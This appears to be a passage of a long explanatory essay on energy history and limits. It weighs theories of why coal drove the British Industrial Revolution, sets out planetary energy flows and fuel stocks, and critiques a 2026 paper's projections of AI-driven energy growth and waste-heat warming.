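The economic historian Robert Allen argues in his VoxEU article *Why the industrial revolution was British* (2011) that cheap energy was one of the causes of the Industrial Revolution. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so inventors could profit from machines that used more coal and fewer workers. Allen gives the example of pottery kilns. Fuel was expensive in China, so builders there led hot air through a series of chambers to reuse its heat. English builders let the heat escape because a better kiln would have cost more than the coal it saved.

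Allen's theory depends on the wage figures, which are disputed. The Progress Forum essay *The last crusade fighting for the holy land of industrialism* lists Judy Stephenson, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf among the historians whose evidence suggests the figures are wrong. Allen answered Humphries in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (2013) with new evidence on women and children.

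Comparisons within England also count against the theory. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, studied 41 English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. The textile industry grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills common, and being near coal made no measurable difference. Early mills ran mainly on water, so this is not very surprising. In 1800 water supplied about 70% of Britain's industrial power and coal about 20%.

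*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2021) compared the growth of European cities between 1300 and 1900 with their distance from coalfields. Distance made no difference before 1750, but afterwards cities nearer to coalfields grew much faster. Because growing cities might have prompted people to look for coal, the paper also used distance from rocks of the age in which most European coal formed, which cities could not influence. An earlier version of the paper attributed about 60% of European city growth between 1750 and 1900 to coal. Fernihough and O'Rourke found that the effect was strong from 1800.

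The two results are compatible. Ships and canals carried coal to much of England, so a comparison of English counties can't show what would happen to a country without coal. The county study also ends in the 1830s, about when steam overtook water as a source of industrial power. Together, the two results suggest that coal did little to start the mechanisation of textiles but a great deal to spread industry afterwards, which supports Wrigley more than Allen. But city size is only a rough guide to prosperity, and coal may have drawn in people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

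The strongest case that coal's growth was a result of rising demand comes from Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*. They examined more than 200 leases under which mine operators in northeast England paid landowners for each ton of coal they dug. If landowners had expected coal to become much harder to mine, they would have demanded high rents for their easy seams or held on to them until prices rose. In a simulation with steeply rising mining costs, rents in the 1740s were 42% of the price of coal at Newcastle, but actual rents averaged about 10%. Clark and Jacks conclude that landowners did not expect costs to rise steeply, and that miners could have produced far more coal before 1760 if customers had wanted it. Demand grew later because of a larger and richer population, cheaper transport, lower taxes and new ways of making iron.

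They also estimated the cost of having no coal in Europe at all. English households burned 22 million tons in the 1860s, and replacing that would have taken 25 million acres of English woodland, almost as much as all the country's farmland. But the forests of the Baltic and British North America could have supplied the wood. Household fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of about 2% of national income, and the effect on industry would have raised the loss by at least another 4%. A 6% loss equals about three years of growth at 2% a year.

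Clark and Jacks call this calculation speculative, and it probably understates the loss. It values coal at its market price, which can be low even if coal would be very hard to replace. It also stops in the 1860s, whereas by 1913 British mines were producing 287 million tons a year. Replacing that much coal with wood, at one acre per ton, would have required woodland five times the size of Great Britain. Imported wood might have replaced coal in the early decades of industrial growth, but hardly on that scale.

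Overseas land was another way past the ceiling. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Europe escaped its shortage of land through coal and the Americas, where enslaved people grew much of its cotton and sugar. He calculated that by 1830 Britain would have needed about 23 million acres of extra sheep pasture to replace American cotton with wool. He considered this overseas land as necessary as coal. But it could not have had the same effect for long, because a field is limited by its yearly harvest, while a coal mine draws on plant growth accumulated over millions of years.

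In explanations based on institutions, growth in energy use is mostly a result of those institutions. Courts that protected property encouraged people to invest in mines and canals, and weak guilds let new trades take on apprentices quickly. But the seventeenth-century Dutch had a highly commercial economy and burned so much peat that they used far more energy per head than their neighbours, yet they did not industrialise first. Good institutions and cheap heat were evidently not enough. Warde sees nothing special in Britain's case beyond a commercial economy that happened to be near accessible coal.

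The fourth explanation is useful knowledge, including the practical skill of craftsmen. In *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, Joel Mokyr argues that Britain led because its engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights were the best in the world. Thomas Newcomen had the idea for a steam engine before 1710 but could not make it pump water until metalworkers near Birmingham helped with the valves. James Watt's first engine, built in Scotland, had a badly fitting cylinder, and he made little progress until he moved to Birmingham in 1774.

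Coal helped to produce the knowledge that made it more useful. Kelly and his co-authors argue that cheap heat allowed Britain to build up its metal trades over centuries, and those trades trained the people who made the machines. The first steam engines pumped water out of mines, and they burned so much fuel that they were profitable only where coal was almost free. The evidence is strongest for Wrigley's more limited claim that growth on the scale of the later nineteenth century needed a source of energy other than plants.

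### Do the leaps form a pattern?

Some writers see the move to fossil fuels as one step in a much longer sequence. In *The energy expansions of evolution* (2017), the biologist Olivia Judson divides the history of life into five epochs, each of which began when organisms started to use a new source of energy. The first organisms lived on geochemical energy from reactions between rocks and water. Later ones captured sunlight, and some of these released oxygen, which allowed others to get much more energy from their food. Animals then began to eat flesh, and finally humans learned to use fire. According to the abstract, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, no source has ever disappeared, so the range available to life has kept growing. Each new source also changed the planet, and those changes shaped later evolution, according to a summary from Freie Universität Berlin.

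In a 2016 paper, Tim Lenton, Peter-Paul Pichler and Helga Weisz compared three biological energy revolutions with three human ones. The biological ones are the first photosynthesis, the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and the spread of plants over land. The human ones are fire, farming and the industrial revolution. In all six, more energy entered the system, materials moved through it differently, and its members organised themselves in new ways. But plants capture their own energy and living things recycle nearly all their materials, while industrial societies run down stocks and discard much of what they use. Lenton and his colleagues think a lasting society would have to use renewable energy and recycle far more.

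The two lists only partly agree. Judson includes flesh, which brought no new energy into the living world because animals that eat other animals use energy that plants or other organisms captured earlier. Lenton, Pichler and Weisz leave flesh out and include land plants, which Judson does not count as a separate source. Only one list includes farming. Anyone looking back over four billion years can choose which events to call leaps, and the choice affects how regular the sequence looks.

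In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of total world output over two million years and found three main periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with the change to farming and 60 times faster with the change to industry. If a third change brought a similar speed-up, output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson treated this projection as only a weak suggestion.

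Hanson's figures measure output, and energy use accelerated less. World energy use grew about 800-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1800, by the estimates given earlier, doubling every 1,200 years on average. It then grew 26-fold by 2024, doubling every 48 years. This 25-fold acceleration is less than half of Hanson's. The early output figures are also mostly estimates of population, because nobody recorded incomes.

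A more serious problem is that three periods give only two changes of speed, too few to estimate how much the next might vary or to tell whether there will be one. The cases are also a biased sample, since only a species that has gone through several leaps can look back and count them. Far more lineages and societies stayed on one source of energy. Bacteria, for example, have flourished for billions of years without moving to Judson's later sources.

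Farming is the best evidence that such changes can recur, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently. But only one industrial revolution did not copy another, as ACOUP's *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022) notes. All later ones borrowed machines, methods or money from countries that had already industrialised, so they provide little evidence of how likely the first was.

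Turnbull (2021), in *Energy, history, and the humanities*, warns against a new determinism among people who use past energy transitions as guides to the future. The record does justify the modest conclusion that a larger source of energy can support a larger economy once people know how to use it cheaply. People had known about coal for centuries before they relied on it, and the British adopted it without exhausting their woods. Reaching a ceiling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a leap.

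### One chance at industrialisation

If coal was a condition for industrial growth, a civilisation that burned its coal and then collapsed might not be able to recover. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that each planet would have "one chance, and one chance only" to develop advanced technology. He thought that once people had used up the coal, oil and rich metal ores, no later species could reach that level from primitive conditions.

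One reply is that plenty of coal is left. By Wrigley's figures, Britain mined about 2.5 billion tons between 1700 and the 1850s, the whole period in which it industrialised. The world now mines that much in about a hundred days, and reserves are hundreds of times larger. But survivors could use only the coal they could reach with hand tools. Early British miners worked seams close to the surface, and most of those are gone. Large open pits elsewhere have exposed thick seams that survivors could dig, at least where the pits had not flooded, though every decade of mining weakens this reply.

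Charcoal could replace coal for making iron, though not in modern quantities. In a 2015 *Aeon* essay on how a society might rebuild without fossil fuels, the science writer Lewis Dartnell points out that steelmakers in Brazil still use it. Wrigley estimated that a ton of bar iron took about 30 tons of dry wood, so woodland covering half of Britain could have fuelled the production of about 1.25 million tons a year. At the same yields, a tenth of the world's present forests could fuel 30 to 70 million tons a year. That is several times what Britain made at the start of the twentieth century, but only 2 to 4% of the steel the world makes today.

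Water could provide much of a recovering society's mechanical power, as it did in Britain in 1800. Robert Owen's cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland ran on water until it closed in 1968. A society that knew how to build generators could also send the power to places far from a river, which early mill owners could not do. But good sites are limited, and British manufacturers turned to steam partly because others had already taken the best ones.

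Survivors would also have plenty of refined metal in the ruins, and books explaining methods that the first industrialisers had to discover for themselves. But written instructions are often not enough. French governments tried throughout the eighteenth century to copy British steel, but French makers still could not produce it at a consistent quality, because the skills passed from worker to worker and nobody had written them down. Books and scrap metal would also be little help to the new species Hoyle had in mind if it appeared millions of years later.

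Hoyle's conclusion is therefore too strong, at least for human survivors within a few centuries of a collapse. They could probably restore machine-made textiles, electricity and some steel with wood, water and salvaged metal. It is less certain that they could build an economy as large as today's, because no society has yet done so without fossil fuels, either its own or another society's. They would have to move from water wheels and charcoal to large-scale solar, wind or nuclear power while energy was still expensive.

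## How much energy can one planet supply, and how long would it last?

The largest flow of energy on Earth is sunlight, which reaches the planet at about 8,000 times the 20.8 terawatts people now use. The largest stock is the deuterium in seawater. At today's rate of use, the deuterium would last longer than the Sun. But if energy use grew by 3% a year, in about 300 years it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth, and if deuterium were the only fuel, it would run out in about 680 years.

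### Sunlight and the other flows

The planet reflects about 30% of the 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach it, according to *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020). The air, land and sea absorb the remaining 122,000 terawatts. This averages 240 watts per square metre over the whole surface, day and night, the figure Kleidon (2020) gives in *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere*. *A fundamental look at supply side energy reserves for the planet* (2022) estimates that about 79,000 terawatts reach the ground and sea. Sunlight also drives the winds, rivers and plant growth, and only geothermal heat and the tides have other sources.

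| Flow | Physical flow (terawatts) | What people could extract (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | |
| Sunlight absorbed by air, land and sea | 122,000 | |
| Sunlight at the surface | 79,000 | 46 of electricity for each 1% of land under panels |
| Wind | 1,000 | up to 250, of which 20 to 75 over land |
| Plant growth | 130, of which 70 on land | up to 40 of electricity, if people burned all land growth |
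| Geothermal heat | 47 | about 1 of electricity |
| Rivers | up to 10 | about 2 |
| Tides | 3.7 | well under 1 |

People use very little of these flows so far. In 2025, solar panels supplied 0.32 terawatts, wind turbines 0.31 and dams about 0.5, based on figures in DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

Kleidon puts the median efficiency of photosynthesis on land at 0.8%, and plants use about half of the energy they capture to keep themselves alive. Power stations that burned everything that grew on land would generate about 40 terawatts of electricity at an optimistic efficiency of 60%, but they would leave no plants for people or other land animals to eat.

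Rivers, geothermal heat and tides, the three smallest flows, could not supply the present economy even together. About 40,000 cubic kilometres of water run off the land each year. If all of it fell to the sea from the land's average height of about 800 metres, it would release 10 terawatts, but only a fraction of that fall happens at places suitable for a dam. Geothermal heat averages less than 0.1 watts per square metre. About 10 terawatts of it rise through dry land, and power stations turn only about a tenth of such low-temperature heat into electricity. Existing geothermal plants draw more heat from their sites than this natural flow provides by cooling rock that took thousands of years to warm up, so they are partly using a stock. Most tidal energy turns into heat in seas where no one could build a barrage.

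### Why turbines weaken the wind

The winds carry heat from the tropics towards the poles, and Kleidon treats them as a heat engine. The tropics absorb 306 watts of sunlight per square metre and the rest of the planet 177. If no heat moved between them, the tropics would be about 59 °C warmer. The engine's power is the heat it carries multiplied by the temperature difference and divided by the temperature of the hot side. Carrying more heat also reduces the temperature difference, so the power has a maximum. It comes when the difference has halved to about 30 °C and each square metre of the tropics loses 32 watts. The tropics cover half the planet, so the average power over the whole surface is

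(32 / 2) × (30 / 305) = 1.6 watts per square metre

or about 800 terawatts. Measurements of the real atmosphere give 2.1 to 2.5 watts, which is more than the supposed maximum, so the model is only a rough guide. But both methods give a total of around 1,000 terawatts, less than 1% of the sunlight the planet absorbs.

A single turbine can capture at most 59% of the energy in the wind that reaches it. It can't take everything, because air that gave up all its motion would stop behind the blades and block the flow. Large groups of turbines face a stricter limit. Near the ground, friction slows the wind and faster air above drags it along. Turbines add a second source of drag. If they take up a share f of the push from above, the wind slows to √(1 − f) of its original speed, and the power they remove is proportional to

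f × √(1 − f)

The turbines' total output is greatest when f is two-thirds. The wind then blows at 58% of its former speed, and the turbines remove 38% of the energy that friction at the ground would otherwise turn into heat. A third of what they remove goes into turbulence behind the blades, which leaves 26% of the original energy as electricity. Adding more turbines would reduce the total output.

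Kleidon applies the 26% to a supply of about 2 watts per square metre and gets a limit of about 0.5 watts per square metre. That is 250 terawatts for the whole planet, or 75 terawatts for the land alone. Small wind farms on good sites yield more than 6 watts per square metre because the wind keeps bringing in energy from outside the farm. In the United States, farms of 100 square kilometres or more typically yield less than 0.5 watts per square metre.

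Other estimates of wind power vary widely. *Estimating maximum global land surface wind power extractability and associated climatic consequences* used three methods and found a maximum of 18 to 68 terawatts over land. Extracting the maximum would change some aspects of the climate about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. *Geophysical limits to global wind power* gives at least 400 terawatts for turbines at the surface and more than 1,800 for devices high in the atmosphere. Kleidon objects that those simulations generated wind energy about 50% faster than the real atmosphere does. The high-altitude figure is also nearly twice the rate at which the atmosphere generates wind energy. In another set of simulations, devices in the jet streams yielded less than 50 terawatts and cut the generation of wind energy by a third. The lower estimates therefore have better support.

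*Comprehending environmental and economic sustainability* (2010) proposes a far lower limit. It argues that wind carries rain inland, so turbines should take less than 1% of the wind's power over land, or at most 5% of present human energy use. But it also puts that wind power at twenty times human energy use, which would make 1% of it equal to 20% of human use, not 5%. The argument depends on a disputed theory about how forests draw moist air from the sea.

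### What limits a solar cell

Solar panels convert sunlight directly into electricity, which avoids the step that makes wind so inefficient. Sunlight loses most of its capacity to do work when it turns into heat at the Earth's surface, and winds can recover very little of it. The Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *Solar, wind, and wave power* concludes that wind and wave devices deplete a natural supply of usable energy, while solar panels add to it.

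The efficiency of solar cells is limited because light arrives in packets, called photons, that carry different amounts of energy. In a semiconductor such as silicon, a photon must carry a minimum energy to free an electron. Weaker photons have no effect, and the surplus energy of stronger ones turns into heat. A material with a higher minimum gets more energy from each photon it uses, but it uses fewer of them. Some freed electrons also fall back and emit light. A cell made of a single material can therefore convert at most about 33% of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity, which is known as the Shockley–Queisser limit. Engineers can exceed it by stacking materials that respond to different colours. Even an infinite stack would reach only 68% in ordinary sunlight, or about 87% with mirrors or lenses to concentrate the light.

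Working solar panels convert about 20% of sunlight into electricity, so panels covering 1% of the world's land would produce 46 terawatts, more than twice the energy people now use in all forms. Covering all the land would produce 4,600 terawatts. Realistic totals depend mostly on how much land people are willing to use. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* draws on surveys that put the practical limit for all renewable sources at 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, or 23 to 114 terawatts. The 2022 estimate is higher, finding that solar panels could supply present primary energy 12 times over, or about 230 terawatts, and wind could supply it twice over.

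### Fuels in the ground

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), by Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin, compares the Earth's main fuel stocks using estimates of resources rather than reserves. Reserves are the fuel that companies can extract at a profit with present or foreseeable technology, while resources include all the fuel geologists know of or suspect, according to Penn State's *Energy Reserves and Resources*. The German geological survey (BGR), in its *Energy Study 2014*, put the world's reserves of non-renewable fuels at 37,646 EJ and its resources at about 15 times as much.

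The difference matters most for coal. Nachtrieb and Smith count 20.8 trillion tons of coal, only about 5% of it in reserves. By Penn State's figures, reserves would last 47 years for oil, 52 for gas and 133 for coal at 2023 rates of use.

The table below shows how long each stock would last if it supplied all the world's energy, starting from Nachtrieb and Smith's baseline of 633 EJ a year. One terawatt-year is 31.6 EJ. Their paper omits thorium and the uranium in seawater, and counts only the energy that present reactors get from uranium ore, so the table adds rough estimates for what it leaves out.

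| Stock | Terawatt-years | Years at constant use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 870 | 43 | 36 | 28 |
| Oil | 1,060 | 53 | 42 | 32 |
| Coal | 18,300 | 910 | 230 | 110 |
| Uranium ore, present reactors | 180 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Uranium ore, breeder reactors | 27,000 | 1,400 | 270 | 125 |
| Thorium ore, breeder reactors | 16,000 | 800 | 220 | 110 |
| Uranium in seawater, breeder reactors | 11 million | 570,000 | 870 | 320 |
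| Deuterium in seawater | 500 billion | 25 billion | 1,900 | 680 |

Uranium appears three times because the energy it yields depends on the reactor. Present reactors mainly split uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Breeder reactors turn the rest into plutonium, which also splits, and could get about 150 times as much energy from each ton. Thorium can fuel a reactor only after a similar conversion. Countries have built few breeders, partly because ordinary uranium has stayed cheap. Estimates of how much uranium is available also vary. IEA SHC's *A Fundamental Look at Supply Side Energy Reserves for the Planet* (2015) includes speculative deposits and uranium from phosphate rock.

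### Deuterium in the oceans

Nachtrieb and Smith use three numbers to calculate how much energy fusion could release from the deuterium in the sea:

1. A cubic metre of seawater holds 33 grams of deuterium. One mole, or 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, weighs 2.014 grams, so this is 16.4 moles.
2. They put the volume of seawater at 1.386 billion cubic kilometres, or 1.386 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Multiplying by 16.4 gives 2.27 × 10¹⁹ moles.
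3. In a complete chain of fusion reactions, six deuterium nuclei become two helium nuclei, two neutrons and two protons, and release 43.2 million electronvolts. That is 7.2 million per nucleus, or 694 billion joules per mole.

The product is 1.58 × 10³¹ joules (15.8 trillion EJ), about 25 million times their combined figure for coal, oil, gas and uranium.

The result is an upper limit. The calculation uses a volume closer to that of all the water on Earth, and the oceans alone hold about 4% less. If the helium-3 that forms along the way did not fuse, each deuterium nucleus would yield about 30% less energy. No one could collect all the deuterium in the sea. Most planned fusion reactors would burn deuterium with tritium, which operators would have to make from the much smaller stock of lithium.

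### Why a huge stock adds so little time

The formula given earlier for the life of a stock takes a slightly different form if growth compounds continuously instead of once a year:

t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rR/D)

Here R is the stock, D is current annual use and r is the growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith write this as t = k/r, where k is the logarithm. In the 1970s, the physicist Albert Bartlett applied the same formula to coal and oil, according to a summary from the American Physical Society.

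At the current rate of energy use, deuterium would last 25 billion years (R/D). If use grew by 3% a year, rR/D would be 750 million, its natural logarithm would be 20.4, and the deuterium would last 20.4/0.03 = 680 years. At 1% growth, the logarithm would be 19.3 and the deuterium would last about 1,900 years.

If energy use grew 3% a year, all the coal, oil, gas and uranium in Nachtrieb and Smith's table would last 115 years. Deuterium holds 25 million times as much energy but would last only six times as long, because the time a stock lasts grows with the logarithm of its size. At this growth rate, a stock a thousand times larger lasts 230 years longer. If people could recover only 1% of the deuterium, it would still last about 530 years.

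The growth rate has a much larger effect, since halving it nearly doubles the time. Steady growth also makes it easy to miss how soon the supply will run out, because each doubling period uses about as much energy as all the time before it. At 3% growth, about half the deuterium would remain 23 years before it ran out.

Bartlett warned in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* that such lifetimes are not predictions. As a fuel becomes harder to extract, its price rises and people use less of it or switch to something else, so production does not rise exponentially until the last ton and then drop to zero.

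### Nachtrieb and Smith's dates

For a flow, k is the natural logarithm of the flow divided by present demand. The sunlight reaching Earth is 8,650 times the paper's baseline, so its k is 9.1. Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water at a k of 10.0.

| Limit | k | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
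|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Surface at 100 °C | 10.0 | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| Ocean deuterium | 19.3 to 22.0 | 1,900 | 680 | 147 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |

A further case covers expansion to other stars, where the speed of light limits growth.

The 15% column is the reason for the paper's title. Nachtrieb and Smith report that electricity use by AI has grown by 15% a year over the last five years, and they expect it to equal the rest of the world's electricity use by about 2050. They calculate that if all energy use grew that fast, the Earth would reach its thermal limit in 67 years. They conclude that if AI-driven growth continues, collecting solar energy in space is the obvious next step. Their assumptions are worth checking because Blue Origin could profit from that step.

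### Testing the 67 years

The 67-year figure is based on all energy use, including that of cars, furnaces and farms, growing as fast as that of data centres, starting immediately. The paper puts AI's share of the world's electricity use in 2024 at 1.5%, but that figure covers data centres of every kind. World electricity demand that year was 27,290 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), so data centres used about 409 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 EJ. That is 1/430 of the energy to which the paper applies the 15% growth rate.

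The thermal limit in the paper is about 14 million EJ a year. Starting from 1.5 EJ, growth of 15% a year takes

ln(14,000,000 / 1.5) / 0.15 = 107 years

If the calculation started from all electricity use, the limit would arrive in 79 years. Newer data hardly change the result. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, which is 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours reported in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). Starting from that share, the limit would still arrive around 2131.

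Even 107 years requires 15% growth throughout, or 23 doublings. After about 40 years, data centres would use more energy than the whole world uses today, and by the end they would use two and a half times as much as all the sunlight that reaches Earth provides. The IEA expects their electricity use to grow by about 14% a year between 2025 and 2030, roughly doubling, but its forecast covers only those five years.

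A temporary boom would barely change the date of the thermal limit. Suppose data centres' energy use grows by 15% a year for 30 years while other energy use grows by 2%, and then all energy use grows by 3%. The boom would bring the limit forward by less than four years, to about 340 years from now. The paper's prediction therefore depends on growth lasting a century or more, and a few decades of rapid growth in AI are not evidence for that.

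Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data. They mention these only in the discussion, and their formulas use a constant growth rate. They also exaggerate the contrast with the past by calling 1% a year the historical growth rate, although they report that energy use has grown by 2.14% a year since 1964. At that rate their thermal limit is about 470 years away, less than half the thousand years they give for ordinary growth.

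The heat calculation has a smaller error. A k of 10.0 implies that the Earth's surface is at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the temperature at which the planet radiates to space. Using the actual surface average of 288 kelvin in the same formula lowers k to 9.3 and the time from 67 years to 62.

The paper also simulates AI's energy demand growing by 15% a year and other demand by 2%. In the simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100 and the deuterium runs out in 2200. But burning the deuterium without passing the paper's own thermal limit would take more than a million years. If demand grew by 15% a year until the deuterium was gone, the planet would have to be hotter than the surface of the Sun to shed the heat.

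### Which conclusions survive

The general argument about exponential growth is correct. If energy use keeps growing by 1 to 3% a year, it will exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth within about 300 to 900 years. Errors in the estimated size of fuel stocks would not change these dates much. At 3% growth, energy use would exceed the output of 33%-efficient solar panels covering the whole planet about 37 years sooner.

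At every growth rate in the table, heat becomes a problem long before deuterium runs out, so fusion could not sustain such growth on Earth for as long as its fuel would last. The boiling point is a very generous limit, because people could not survive nearly that much warming.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that physical limits are too distant to stop AI from greatly speeding up economic growth this century. Its conclusion is about economic output, which can grow faster than energy use, so it need not contradict Nachtrieb and Smith's conclusion about energy. But if growth in output required equal growth in energy, physical limits could matter this century, because energy use growing by 30% a year would reach the 2023 paper's thermal limit in about 33 years.

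If energy use stopped growing, one planet could supply it for as long as people could live there. Deuterium could provide ten times present energy use for 2.5 billion years, and solar panels on about 5% of the land could provide the same amount for as long as the Sun shone steadily.

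## How much heat can the planet shed?

Abundant clean power could stop the build-up of carbon dioxide, but it would not remove the limit on heat, because energy from a fusion reactor turns into heat just as energy from coal does. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and its surface must get warmer to radiate more. By a simple calculation, people could use about 500 times as much energy as they do now before waste heat alone warmed the surface by 6 °C. If energy use grew 2% a year, it would reach that level in about 315 years.

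### The energy balance

The calculation compares the heat Earth takes in with the heat it gives off. This version follows *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025), a study of how long a planet can stay habitable if its inhabitants' energy use keeps growing.

Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square metre to a surface facing the Sun at Earth's distance. Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, but its surface has four times the disc's area, so the average is 340 watts per square metre. Earth reflects about 30% of this, a fraction called its albedo, and absorbs the other 238 watts.

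A surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is its temperature in kelvins (K). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero, −273 °C. Earth's surface averages 288 K (15 °C) and so radiates 390 watts per square metre. Only 238 of these watts, or 61%, reach space, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the radiation and send part of it back down.

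If people add q watts of waste heat per square metre, the surface warms until the outgoing heat matches the total coming in:

238 + q = 0.61 × σT⁴

Dividing this by the same equation for today's climate, in which q is practically zero and T is 288, cancels the greenhouse factor and leaves

(T/288)⁴ = 1 + q/238

The waste heat that causes a warming of ΔT is therefore

q = 238 × [(1 + ΔT/288)⁴ − 1]

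For 6 K of warming, the term in round brackets is 1.0208 and its fourth power is 1.086, so q is 20.5 watts per square metre. Over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that is 10,400 terawatts, 500 times the 20.8 terawatts people used in 2025.

| Warming from waste heat | Power (terawatts) | Multiple of 2025 use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% | Years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 1,700 | 80 | 440 | 220 | 150 |
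| 6 K | 10,400 | 500 | 625 | 315 | 210 |
| 12 K | 21,500 | 1,030 | 700 | 350 | 235 |
| 42 K | 88,000 | 4,200 | 840 | 420 | 280 |
| 85 K (surface at 100 °C) | 220,000 | 10,600 | 930 | 470 | 310 |

Balbi and Lingam use warming thresholds of 6 K and 42 K. They take the first from simulations by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw, in which rapid warming of about 6 K caused a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, partly because species died out after losing others they depended on. With 42 K of warming, the surface would average about 330 K. Large amounts of water vapour would then reach the upper atmosphere, and the planet would gradually lose its oceans to space. Climate scientists call this a moist greenhouse, and their estimates of the surface temperature at which it begins range from about 320 to 340 K.

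The 12 K threshold is based on how much heat people can survive. Research by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber suggests that about 7 K of warming would make parts of the tropics too hot for people to survive, and that about 12 K would do the same to most of the land where people now live.

### Waste heat today

Present energy use, spread over the whole planet, comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam compare this with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air, more than sixty times as much. By the formula above, today's waste heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Skeptical Science's *Greenhouse warming 100 times greater than waste heat* explains that burning coal releases its heat once, while the carbon dioxide it produces keeps trapping heat long afterwards. If energy use grew by 2% a year, waste heat would take about 210 years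 to match the present greenhouse figure.

Waste heat is unevenly distributed. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) estimated that waste heat from non-renewable sources averaged 0.028 watts per square metre worldwide in 2005, but 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. It also cites figures of 2.1 for Japan and 4.2 for the Netherlands. In the United States and western Europe, waste heat amounted to as much as 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide, according to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from UCAR, the American consortium that manages the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

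Flanner, an atmospheric scientist at that centre, added this heat to a global climate model. The amounts for 2005 and 2040 caused no detectable continental-scale warming. In the scenario for 2100, the global average reached 0.19 watts, which implies growth of about 2% a year. The model then showed industrial regions warming by 0.4 to 0.9 °C.

In a later climate-modelling study, Guang Zhang of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and two colleagues calculated that waste heat from big northern cities warms parts of North America and Eurasia by as much as 1 °C in winter, according to NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency. This conflicts with Flanner's result for 2005, which showed a smaller effect, and the influence of today's waste heat on regional weather is still uncertain. Zhang's warming is regional and seasonal, so it doesn't contradict the tiny global average.

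### From Budyko to Murphy

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko gave an early warning about waste heat in *Effect of Solar Radiation Variations* (1969), in a passage that Balbi and Lingam quote. He wrote that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat people produced would be "comparable with the energy coming from the sun" within two hundred years. World energy use was then about 6 terawatts, so his estimate implies growth of about 5% a year.

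In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that world energy use would grow by 7% a year, a rate based on Western economies during the post-war boom. He calculated that waste heat would cause 1 K of warming, the most he thought people should allow, by about 2050. At 7% a year, energy use would have grown about thirtyfold between 1975 and 2025. Actual growth was closer to 2% a year, which gives less than a threefold increase.

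In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) repeated von Hoerner's calculation with newer data. They found that energy use had grown by 2.6% a year since 1850 and by 2.0% a year since 1975. They calculated that waste heat would reach a warming limit of 12 K in 2120 if energy use grew at von Hoerner's 7% a year, in 2290 at 2.6% and in 2370 at 2.0%.

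In a 2008 article, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimated that waste heat would warm the planet by about 10 K in 350 years if energy trends continued, which again implies growth of about 2% a year. At 1% growth, the same warming would take about 700 years by the formula. The climate blog In It for the Gold (2008) concluded from Chaisson's argument that it would take only about 450 years, but by then energy use would have grown by a factor of only 88, and the added heat would warm the planet by less than 1 K.

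The best-known version of this calculation comes from the physicist Tom Murphy. In *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a 2011 post on Do the Math, Murphy started from 12 terawatts and assumed growth of 2.3% a year, because that rate multiplies energy use by ten every century. Murphy had found a higher rate, 2.9%, for the United States since 1650. *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy's 2022 article in *Nature Physics*, repeated the calculation from 14 terawatts in the year 2000 and found that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

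Murphy did not offer this as a forecast, and called the assumptions deeply flawed in the 2011 post. The 2022 article uses the boiling date to show that such growth can't continue, which is the first step in an argument that economic growth must end too. Murphy expects fuel shortages or a smaller population to stop the growth long before heat does.

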